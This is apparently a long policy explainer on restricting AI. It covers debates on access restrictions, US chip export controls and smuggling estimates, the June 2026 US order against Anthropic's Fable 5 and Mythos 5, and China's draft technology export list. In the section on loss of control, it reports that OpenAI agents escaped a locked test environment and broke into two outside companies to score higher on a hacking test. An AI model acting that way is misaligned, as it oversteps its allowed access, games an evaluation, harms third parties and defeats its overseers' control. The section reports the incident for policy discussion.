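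Kapoor and Narayanan describe three marks of an extraordinary intervention. One is that it is precautionary, meaning that it restricts people because officials expect harm, rather than because harm has occurred. Such a restriction is harder to justify when a less restrictive measure, such as better defences, could deal with the same risk.

A limit on releasing models also restricts the companies that make them and the public that would benefit from them, although the people directly responsible for the harm are a small number of criminals.

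Finally, the executive acts alone, through an emergency declaration or an order, and bypasses the normal government procedures that make it accountable for restricting people's freedom.

An intervention may have only some of these marks, and the authors don't rule out even one that has them all, but they say each additional mark calls for a stronger justification. They regard US chip export controls as modest, because countries routinely restrict sales of sensitive goods.

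The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which came a month after the essay, fits the description well. Officials acted on a jailbreak rather than a known attack, the burden fell on Anthropic and its customers, and a cabinet secretary imposed the order by letter. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) adds that the administration had recently clashed with Anthropic over the military use of Claude, so observers could reasonably wonder whether it was also punishing an uncooperative company. The order also showed other countries that Washington could cut off their access to American AI at will, which gives them a reason to choose Chinese models.

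Kapoor and Narayanan's other main claim is that restrictions must escalate as control erodes. They argue that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium and that capable adversaries can match the frontier within months. A government that insists on denying people a capability will therefore find each measure insufficient. After restricting the leading hosted models, it would have to restrict open-weight models, then other companies' hosted models, and then require permission for each release. It might also have to limit where researchers can travel. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of restriction to say in advance where they would stop.

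*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives some reasons not to rely on restricting access to AI. Criminals can ignore a licence requirement, and inspecting data centres becomes less practical as training gets cheaper. Restriction also makes more of the economy depend on a few models, so one flaw can affect many products. If a policy relies on a single chokepoint, its protection fails all at once when the weights leak or a new method makes training much cheaper, and a society that has neglected its other defences suffers more.

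The claim is sound for a government that wants to deny access to a fixed capability permanently, because costs keep falling. But a government can also give up the attempt. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of encryption software, proposed a back door into private communications and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released such software. Courts and the executive branch later rolled the restrictions back. Kapoor and Narayanan use this history as a warning, but it also shows that escalation is not inevitable. Their contrasting example is dynamite, which led to terrorist attacks and helped bring about lasting FBI surveillance.

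Some supporters of control have said how far it should go. Hendrycks and colleagues would ban publishing the weights of models that perform at the level of an expert virologist. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a post from August 2026, would limit intervention to AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm. Amodei opposes a ban on open-weight models as a category. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or hosted, along with stricter chip controls and action against large-scale distillation.

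Amodei's limit is less clear than it looks, because a mandatory test has little force unless a model that fails it must stay private, which makes the test work like a release licence. He also says that testing would have to be global, including China, to be effective. A rule that applies only to the current frontier is easier to keep narrow, since it stops covering older models as the frontier advances. However, it stops covering them even if they are dangerous.

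### Whether a few months are worth having

R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only decides who gets it easily. Even if a restriction only decides who gets easy access, it can delay harm and give defenders a head start. When Anthropic announced its first Mythos model in April 2026, it gave access only to selected companies, many of them responsible for critical infrastructure, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems.

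Critics of restriction accept part of this argument. Kapoor and Narayanan write that limiting access may help in the short run, and that testing before release could give defenders more time. The Stimson Center's writers concede that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. They object that restrictions absorb money and attention that should go to defence. The two sides therefore disagree less about the value of an adaptation buffer than about whether governments would use it.

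Another reply is that resilience may come too late. Amodei worries that capable models could help someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case, for which his example is Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that sped Covid-19 vaccines into production. Kapoor and Narayanan think that an attacker would still need materials, special equipment and practical skill that no text can supply, and that governments can tighten control of those now. The main question is how much longer these physical obstacles will remain after AI has supplied the missing knowledge.

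People make the same argument about hacking. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Nathan Lambert summarises it as the fear that digital infrastructure will not be ready before an open-weight Mythos appears. He answers that a broad policy against open models could itself weaken cybersecurity.

Slow defences strengthen the case for delay only if the delay can last long enough. Suppose a defence takes 24 months to build and an equivalent open-weight model appears after 5. Keeping the first model private then provides about a fifth of the time needed. To gain the other 19 months, governments would have to hold back every other developer, which would require much of the escalation that Kapoor and Narayanan describe. A five-month delay is more useful against a software flaw that a company can patch in weeks than against a new virus, even though the argument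 from slow defences is most compelling in biology.

### Loss of control is a different problem

Besides being misused by people, AI systems may act against the wishes of those running them, and this can happen before a capability has spread at all. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The agents reached the internet and broke into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a hacking test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause training. He later said developers might have to slow down to give society time to adapt.

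By Kapoor and Narayanan's criteria, a rule about how OpenAI tests its agents needs less justification than a ban on selling a model that criminals might misuse. The rule would restrict the company directly responsible for the break-ins, and it would respond to harm that has already happened. Whether it bypassed the normal process would depend on how the government made it.

In 2025 the two considered catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes disaster by pursuing aims its makers didn't intend, the most speculative of the risks they discussed. They meant that the true risk might be zero and that research could help settle whether it is. They also admitted that some measures that promote resilience, such as open releases and competing regulators, could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommended pursuing those measures cautiously and being ready to change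 course.

After the summer's incidents, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) returned to the subject in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, where they looked for a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) called for a broad set of defences in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They put resilience at the centre and treated alignment, or making AI systems act as people intend, as only one part.

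Some AI workers want the government to be able to slow AI development itself. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported in July that the signatories of a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" included senior executives. According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), the statement urges the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. The signatories thus treat technical means as necessary for political control. A government can't hold companies to a slower pace unless it can measure how fast they are developing AI.

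This risk is easier to control politically while only the few frontier developers have the capability. Once a less cautious developer publishes the weights of an equivalent model, someone who means no harm could run it without adequate supervision and lose control of it.

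## Export controls on chips and rented computing power

A model file can cross a border in minutes, but the chips that train and run it have to travel by ship or plane, and few companies can make them. US export policy on AI relies on that difference. The policy has kept a lot of computing power out of China, though smugglers have got a good deal through. Until November 2026, it also let Chinese companies rent computing power on chips they couldn't buy.

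### Why chips are a chokepoint

Nvidia, a US company, designs most of the specialised chips that leading AI developers use. TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes those machines. A government that can influence these three companies can affect nearly every AI developer in the world.

US export law applies to the foreign companies because they depend on American technology. The foreign direct product rule extends that law to chips made abroad with certain US tools or designs, even if the chips never enter the United States. A reseller in Singapore may therefore need the US government's permission to send a Taiwanese-made chip to Shanghai.

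Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) traces the idea behind export controls on chips to the Cold War, when a country's computing power depended almost entirely on its hardware. According to the article, this probably no longer holds, because developers now gain so much from better methods.

### How a control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, keeps a list of items that need an export licence for some destinations. A seller starts by classifying the chip. Advanced AI chips have the code 3A090, and computers that contain them have the code 4A090. The classification depends mainly on total processing performance, or TPP:

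TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. This puts chips that calculate at different precisions on one scale. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Since October 2023, a TPP of 4,800 has been enough to put a data-centre chip in the strictest category.

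The seller then checks where the chip is going, who will own it and what they will do with it. The rules depend on where the buyer's parent company is based as well as where the buyer is, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Japan needs a licence that a Japanese company doesn't. Organisations on BIS's Entity List face extra licence requirements.

If the sale needs a licence, the seller applies to BIS, which can refuse it, grant it, or grant it with conditions. Under the rules, officials presume refusal for some sales and judge others case by case.

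After shipment, officials or the manufacturer may visit the buyer to check that the chips are there. One Chinese broker told reporters that a $120 million order was big enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff. A visit shows only where the chips are that day, which is one reason Congress is considering a bill to require ongoing checks on their location.

### The rules from 2022 to early 2026

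The first US controls covered chipmaking equipment and particular companies, such as the Chinese manufacturer Huawei. In October 2022, the Commerce Department extended them to all advanced chips with certain characteristics, and a year later it tightened them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that the tightening made smuggling more profitable.

Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips that complied with the rules. One of these, the H20, was slow at training but had fast memory, which helps in running a model. China imported almost $18 billion worth before April 2025, when the Commerce Department began to require a licence for the H20 too. The department lifted the restriction in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip.

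In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have set up a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers, along with controls on some model weights. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. The rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this left companies unsure whether parts that repeated older guidance still applied.

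In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China. The H200 is more powerful than the H20 but a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips. By early 2026, approved Chinese customers could buy it if the US government received 25% of the sale's value. The government therefore gained a financial interest in sales that the 2022 controls were meant to prevent. Trump also considered allowing Blackwell sales but backed away.

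### Renting, and the Nvidia affair

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy restricted chips could legally rent time on them. BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley Rein recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy Nvidia chips and let a company in Beijing train a model on them over the internet.

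Megaspeed, a Singaporean data-centre company, was one of the largest buyers in the region. *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang and China* (Mollman, 2026) traces the US investigation of the company, relying heavily on New York Times reporting. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in late 2024, suspecting that it was helping China get restricted technology. An official who visited one of its Malaysian data centres saw Nvidia equipment still in boxes. In August 2025, Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators, which troubled some of them because they hadn't ruled out investigating Nvidia itself. The Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause its work. A sister company of Megaspeed bought at least $4.8 billion of equipment between June 2024 and February 2026, continuing for more than a year after the investigation began.

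The matter became a public scandal on 29 October 2026, when The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed Alice Huang, an executive linked to Megaspeed, was passing information to Beijing and had targeted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her. *AI and spies* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reported that Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November after admitting an extramarital affair. Nvidia's board reinstated him eleven days later. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reported that investigations were continuing and that Nvidia had set up a board committee on export controls. Trump said the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang. China called the spying allegations baseless.

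Testimony by Nvidia's Jensen Huang to a Senate committee on 3 December shows how little a manufacturer may know about where its chips end up. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted chips and blamed its "customers' customers' customer". According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he also said that Nvidia had tried to inspect its shipments to Megaspeed until it got the impression that Megaspeed didn't want it to see all the boxes. Nvidia then stopped selling to Megaspeed, though Huang said it had found no proof that the company smuggled chips.

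Officials had been working on a rule about rented computing power before the scandal became public. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that issuing the rule could help Commerce answer its critics. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal therefore probably affected the rule's timing more than the decision to write one.

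The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the rule's text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is odd for a Commerce rule. A few days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly blamed Commerce for failing to blacklist Megaspeed, although several other departments had supported blacklisting it for months.

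### The rule of November 2026

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so companies must obey it while the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) collects comments. The comment period ends on 19 January 2027. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) uses the term "Super Intelligence", or SI, throughout. A recent executive order made this the new official name for artificial intelligence, so "advanced SI models" are the same models that the older rules called AI.

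The rule's main addition is a licence requirement for chips going to any data centre in the world that the seller knows will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. A subsidiary counts if its ultimate parent is based in one of these places. In US export law, knowing includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a seller can't avoid the rule by not asking questions. BIS decides each application case by case.

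Morrison Foerster explains that "significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 760 H100s, at 15,800 TPP each. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share their work over a network.

A data centre's owner or operator also needs a licence if the centre takes on a large Chinese customer after its chips have arrived, even though the chips haven't moved. Data centres that served such customers before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions".

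Commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, are exempt. BIS reasons that they don't pose the same threat to national security. The exemption may be hard to police, because the chips that rank videos can also train a language model, and data centre operators don't necessarily know what their customers are running.

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the exporter reports the sale. BIS says it may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them.

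The table applies the rule to some invented cases.

| Transaction | Does it need an export licence? |
|---|---|
| Advanced chips for a company in China | Yes, as before |
| Chips for a Malaysian company's data centre in Malaysia | Yes, newly |
| Chips for a US company's data centre in Malaysia | No, if the exporter reports the sale and the centre has no large Chinese customers |
| Chips for a data centre in Japan that rents out 2,000 H100s' worth of computing power to a Chinese AI developer | Yes, newly |
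| Chips for a data centre in Japan whose Chinese customers rent 500 H100s' worth in all | No |
| Chips for a data centre in Japan that runs a Chinese retailer's recommender system | No, whatever the amount |

BIS presumes that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. A separate part of the rule removes some ways of showing this when the chip's designer is based in a country to which exports need a licence. Without this change, a Chinese company could design an AI chip, describe it as something else and have it made in Taiwan.

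A Chinese company could apparently get around the limit on rented computing power by renting just under 760 H100s' worth in each of several unconnected data centres. This would work badly for one large training run, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but well for answering users' requests, which each centre can do alone.

The legal basis is also open to challenge. BIS has narrowed, but not fully abandoned, its old position that renting computing power is not an export, and the licence applies to the chips rather than the rental. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls some of the claims in the rule about the legal status of earlier data-centre deals "contestable".

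### How many chips get through

Smuggled chips are diverted from the legal supply chain and then sold to buyers in China. Epoch AI's researchers estimated the total in two separate ways, one based on diversions and the other on sales in China. They counted in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100 chip.

The first estimate starts from public allegations of diversion from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It subtracts for claims that might be false or overstated, then adds for undetected smuggling. The median assumption is that journalists and investigators detect about a quarter of smuggling, a figure influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. The resulting median is about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

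The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the average number of chips each sells. For 2024, the researchers assumed there were between 38 and 150 sellers, with average sales of 204 to 12,000 chips a year. They added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The median estimate was about 700,000 chips.

Combining the two gave a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's total AI computing power and roughly what xAI, a leading US developer, had at the time. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rented abroad.

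The range, though wide, may still be too narrow. The researchers combined the estimates by averaging random draws from each, which they acknowledge shrinks the range. This is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are largely independent, but both probably rely on some of the same cases and news reports. Earlier estimates by the think tank CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk are close to Epoch AI's, but this is weak confirmation, since ChinaTalk built on CNAS's figures and Epoch AI borrowed from its method.

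Two cases account for about 90% of the alleged diversion. In one, US prosecutors charged employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, with diverting $2.5 billion of servers containing Nvidia chips through a front company. The prosecutors explicitly allege that $510 million worth reached China, but other passages in the indictment suggest that at least half of the total did.

The other is Megaspeed, which imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 could be in China or in boxes elsewhere. Malaysian authorities are investigating a Megaspeed subsidiary, and the US Justice Department is investigating Megaspeed itself. If the missing chips were somewhere legal, the alleged total would fall by about 40%.

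Much smaller shipments also get through. C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. They bought the chips as part of larger contracts, through companies without the proper credentials. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and its defence industry. C4ADS also traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. It describes a third route, through companies whose real owners are hard to identify, and Megaspeed is again the example.

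C4ADS counted only chips named in public documents, so its totals are far below the real traffic. The totals suggest that a research group that needs a few dozen chips could probably still get them, even after a crackdown on the big diversions.

American prosecutors can reach only part of the trade. According to a plea deal, Hao Global, another company on Epoch AI's list, sent 1,776 H100s that reached China. But selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so sellers there can advertise openly, and prosecutors have to concentrate on the people who get the chips out of the legal supply chain.

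### What the controls have done in China

The controls have most clearly affected the amount of computing power in China. According to Epoch AI, the alleged diversions equal roughly a quarter of what China imported legally or made itself, which implies about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from those two sources. Adding the median estimate for smuggled chips brings the total to about 1.9 million. The smuggled chips are roughly 3% of the world's stock, so China has between 7% and 10% in total. That share is low for a country with several of the world's leading AI developers, even though smuggling raised its supply by about half.

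Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Buyers wouldn't pay that much if they could easily get enough chips legally.

The earlier formula for the spread of a capability gives a rough estimate of the delay. If the cost of reaching a given capability halves every 6.5 months, a developer on a fixed budget who pays double for computing power waits another 6.5 months, and one who pays 50% more waits about another 4 months. But this assumes that smugglers can supply any quantity at that price, which is doubtful for a frontier training run.

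The shortage probably affects running models at least as much as training them. A company short of chips has to serve fewer users, charge more or do fewer experiments. Even Chatham House, which argues against relying on the controls, accepts evidence that they limit Chinese companies' computing resources.

The effect on model quality is much harder to see. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro only 64 days after a hosted model first reached its level. Chatham House's main example is the earlier case of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that produced a competitive model at a far lower cost than its US rivals. Chatham House attributes this to better memory management and to synthetic data, meaning training examples written by AI models. But some of that data may have come from distilling American models. Reuters found that Chinese developers do this partly to make up for a lack of chips. If DeepSeek did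 the same, the controls were working as intended, and the company used distillation to get round them.

Nobody can observe what Chinese developers would have achieved with unlimited chips, so a lag of two or three months doesn't show whether export controls had no effect or stopped China from taking the lead.

The most disputed effect of the export controls is on Chinese chipmaking. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, has argued for years that American companies should compete in China, because this keeps Chinese developers dependent on US technology and makes it harder for Huawei to replace Nvidia. If he is right, the controls give Huawei a protected home market. His argument could still be right even though Nvidia earns more if the government believes him.

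When Washington allowed sales of the H20 chip again in 2025, though, Beijing restricted imports. The Chinese government apparently wanted domestic chips whatever the United States permitted, and it had been subsidising its chip industry for years before October 2022. Chatham House also mentions Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, a 2023 phone whose 5G capability surprised US officials. The phone shows that Chinese engineers can work around a control, but making a phone chip is much easier than making millions of AI chips. The controls have probably strengthened a policy of substitution that Beijing would have pursued anyway. They also make that policy harder to carry out, because they deny Chinese factories some of the best chipmaking equipment.

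People who disagree about whether the controls work often mean different things by success. Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, told the December hearing that the door to China must be "slammed shut". By that standard, the smuggling of 660,000 H100-equivalents is a clear failure. Huang judges the controls by how much of the world builds on American technology, so every lost sale counts against them. Chatham House judges them by whether they will prevent China from developing advanced AI, and concludes that they won't.

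BIS's new rule aims more modestly to "undermine" the ability of companies in certain countries to use American chips for advanced models. The evidence fits that aim best. Chinese developers have fewer chips, pay more for them, and stay close to the frontier partly by copying. A government that needs a lead of only some months, or wants its companies to be able to run many more copies of their models, can reasonably call this a partial success.

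Chatham House prefers combining several kinds of control, including checks on who uses frontier models through the cloud. It also criticises the US government for changing course so often that allies can't plan around its policy. For example, the administration allowed the H200 sales while Congress was trying to restrict chip sales.

That conflict continued in July 2026, when Chinese officials objected to a move by members of Congress to add three export-control measures to the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December, Scott gave the plan its final approval. One of the measures, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

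### What chip controls can and cannot target

Chip controls are well suited to limiting frontier AI because training a frontier model takes so much computing power in one place. Suppose a Chinese company rents about 760 H100s, just under the new limit. At 40% of their top speed on 16-bit numbers, which is realistic for training, the chips would perform about 3 × 10^17 operations per second. They would need about seven years to perform the 6.6 × 10^25 operations that Epoch AI estimates were used to train GPT-5.

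Kimi K2.5 roughly matched GPT-5 with an eleventh of the computing power, and training it on the same rented chips would take less than eight months. A limit that makes training a frontier model impractical is therefore a much smaller obstacle to matching that model once methods have improved.

Because the limit counts processing performance instead of chips, faster chips don't loosen it, but better training methods do. If the computing power needed for a given result halves every nine months, as it did in image recognition, a task that takes 760 H100s today will take about 47 in three years. A government trying to prevent that task would have to keep lowering the limit until it covered ordinary university laboratories, and the purchases C4ADS found show how hard it is to stop orders of that size. A government that wants to restrict only frontier models can leave the limit where it is, or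 even raise it, as long as the leading training runs keep growing.

People can also use a published model from a country that the controls don't cover. A criminal in London can run one of Moonshot's models on a rented server, and nobody in the transaction needs an export licence.

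## Legal controls on model weights and on access to models

Export law can also apply to the model itself, although a file is much harder to control than a chip. Cremean (2026) describes export controls as rules on the movement of goods, services, technology, information and money across borders. It is clear when a chip has crossed a border, but less clear whether a company in California exports its model when it answers a question typed in Shanghai or posts the weights on a website that people there can visit.

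### How export law reaches a file

The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, cover software and technical information as well as machines. Emailing a controlled blueprint to another country is an export. Showing it to a foreign engineer in the United States is also an export. Lawyers call this a deemed export because the law treats it as a shipment to the engineer's home country.

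The regulations exclude anything "published", meaning anything the public can get and pass on without restriction. Even a company on the Entity List may download a published file without an export licence.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations to the export control list, as 4E091. A company would have needed a licence to export these weights to most of the world, with exceptions for firms based in the United States and close allies. The rule did not cover published weights, and *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises it for leaving most open-source AI development uncontrolled. The rule also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open-weight one, so the control would have loosened as open models improved.

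The threshold was high enough to exclude Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open-weight model at the time, which Meta trained using about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. By Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-5 also fell below it, so OpenAI could have sent that model's weights abroad without a licence under 4E091.

The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply. As a result, officials who wanted to restrict a particular model a year later had no working entry on the control list.

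### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic received Lutnick's letter at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June 2026. The letter's main demand was that Anthropic apply for an "individually-validated license" before exporting or transferring either model to any destination, or to any foreign person "wherever located" (NewsTimes, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026).

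The letter was legally an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell one company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence, without first publishing a rule or asking for comments. The public couldn't read the letter until Bloomberg obtained it and published it on 16 June.

The letter relied on a regulation about military intelligence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that BIS can use it when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. But the order covered every foreigner, so a hospital in Canada needed the same licence as a Chinese spy agency. The letter also didn't say which military use Lutnick had in mind.

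An export licence normally names who will receive the item, but Anthropic had hundreds of millions of users whose nationality it couldn't check. Blocking users by location wouldn't have satisfied the order, which also covered foreigners in the United States, so the company switched off both models for everyone.

The two sides gave different reasons for the export controls. A senior administration official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities in Fable 5, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. In the official's account, the flaw was only part of the problem, and the company's reaction to the government's concerns had damaged trust and led to the controls.

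Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak, which essentially involved asking the model to read a particular program's code and fix any flaws. Security staff do this every day. The company reviewed the report that it believed lay behind the order and said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same work. Anthropic argued that no company could launch a new frontier model if the government applied this standard to everyone.

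Anthropic says the testers who failed to find a universal jailbreak before launch included the UK's AISI, several private organisations and the US government itself. Their failure supports the company's description of the flaw as narrow, but doesn't show that it was harmless. When a model repairs a program, it can also reveal how to attack it, and the danger depends on how hard the program's flaws are to find. The government published no evidence about how hard they were to find.

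Members of Congress asked for an explanation in a letter of 18 June, calling the order a significant new use of export powers that raised questions for the whole US AI industry (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). On 23 June the company Legion Legaltech sued the government.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls in two steps. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported on 27 June that a second letter let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign staff could also use it again. Fable 5 remained unavailable until the department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after the order.

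Mythos 5 became available again before Fable 5, even though it had fewer safeguards. This makes sense because export licensing works best when the seller already knows the buyers. Officials could approve Mythos 5's short list of vetted customers by name, while Fable 5 was open to the public.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the Commerce Department had the power to issue the order. Its argument is clearest for foreigners inside the United States. Giving them access is a "deemed export" only if it involves a "release" of technology or source code, and BIS said in a 2016 rule that merely potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. People who use Fable 5 send prompts and get answers without seeing the weights, the architecture or the code.

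The department's best reply is that users can extract a model's abilities from its answers, by distillation. The essay compares this to ordinary software, which programmers write as readable source code and a computer translates into object code it can run. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from the object code, but the regulations still don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The essay argues that the possibility of distilling a model likewise isn't enough to make access to it a release.

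The comparison with source code is weaker in practice than in law. Reconstructing source code is slow, whereas US agencies say that Moonshot distilled Fable 5 on a large scale within weeks. But distillation produces a different model with its own weights. It copies what the original can do without revealing the information that the deemed export rule protects, which is how the original works.

When people abroad use a model, only its answers cross the border. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that some answers could themselves be controlled technology, for instance if they contained information needed to build a controlled weapon. This would be a sounder basis for restricting those particular answers, but it wouldn't support an order that named two whole models and covered their answers on unrelated subjects such as cooking.

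The essay also gives Anthropic a possible defence under the exclusion for widely available software. If letting people use a model counts as giving it to them, as the government's theory holds, then Anthropic had already given Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, and the model starts to look published. If use doesn't count, there was no export to license. The defence is uncertain because Anthropic's terms limit what customers may do with the service, and it would hardly help with Mythos 5, which was never available to the general public.

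According to Mayer Brown, treating an AI model as a controlled item is new, and so is treating access to it as an export. The government lifted the controls a week after the lawsuit, so the courts may never rule on either point. When BIS restricted rented computing power in November, it applied the licence requirement to the chips, which avoided a similar argument over whether the rental was an export.

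### China's Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) and science ministry proposed in Announcement No. 48 to add 40 technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, and the rest concern medicine and solar power. The public could comment until 15 November.

The thresholds for AI models are in a draft annex. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in the magazine Nanfengchuang, explains that the core technology of a large model would be restricted if the model meets any one of these conditions:

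- its developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters (another word for weights);
- it is among the ten most capable models in the world.

Exporting a restricted technology requires a licence, and exporting a prohibited one is banned. The draft would also restrict the export of models trained on "important data" and prohibit the export of models trained on "core data", a category in Chinese law for information vital to national security or the economy. Both rules would apply to models of any size.

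The size conditions catch different models. A common rule of thumb for the computing power used in training is:

C = 6 × N × D

C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Many recent models have a large number of parameters but use only a small fraction of them for each token. Suppose a model has 2 trillion parameters, uses 50 billion for each token and trains on 30 trillion tokens. Training takes 9 × 10^24 operations, about an eleventh of the threshold, but the model still qualifies because of its total size.

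A developer could avoid the size condition by stopping at 1.9 trillion parameters. The ranking condition would be harder to avoid. It moves with the frontier, so a model stops meeting it once ten better ones exist. The other two conditions are fixed, but the government plans to adjust them. The ministry's spokesperson said it would remove technologies from the list once they were no longer advanced, according to 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

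The new list is still a draft, but anyone exporting one of the 40 technologies must already register with the ministry first. This duty began on 16 October and lasts until the final list takes effect. It applies when a Chinese owner transfers the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control, and it covers exports that were already under way when it began. The ministry can add other cases by notice. Exporters must state the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price.

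The condition about foreign control probably reflects the case of Manus, a company that developed an AI agent in China and then moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025 for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. The Chinese government prohibited the deal in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it was independent again.

The Chinese draft does not treat ordinary use of a hosted model as an export. The ministry's spokesperson confirmed this in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua. A customer in Berlin can use even a restricted model through an API, an app or a website, but installing it on the customer's own servers there would require a licence, because the technology would leave China. The draft therefore controls transfers, which the US order had trouble identifying, while allowing the hosted access that the US order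 stopped.

| Measure | What counts as an export | Models covered | Weights already public | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Transfer of the weights | Closed models above 10^26 operations | Excluded | The government never enforced it |
| US order of June 2026 | Transfer of the model or use by any foreign person | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Not applicable; both were hosted | The government lifted it after 18 days |
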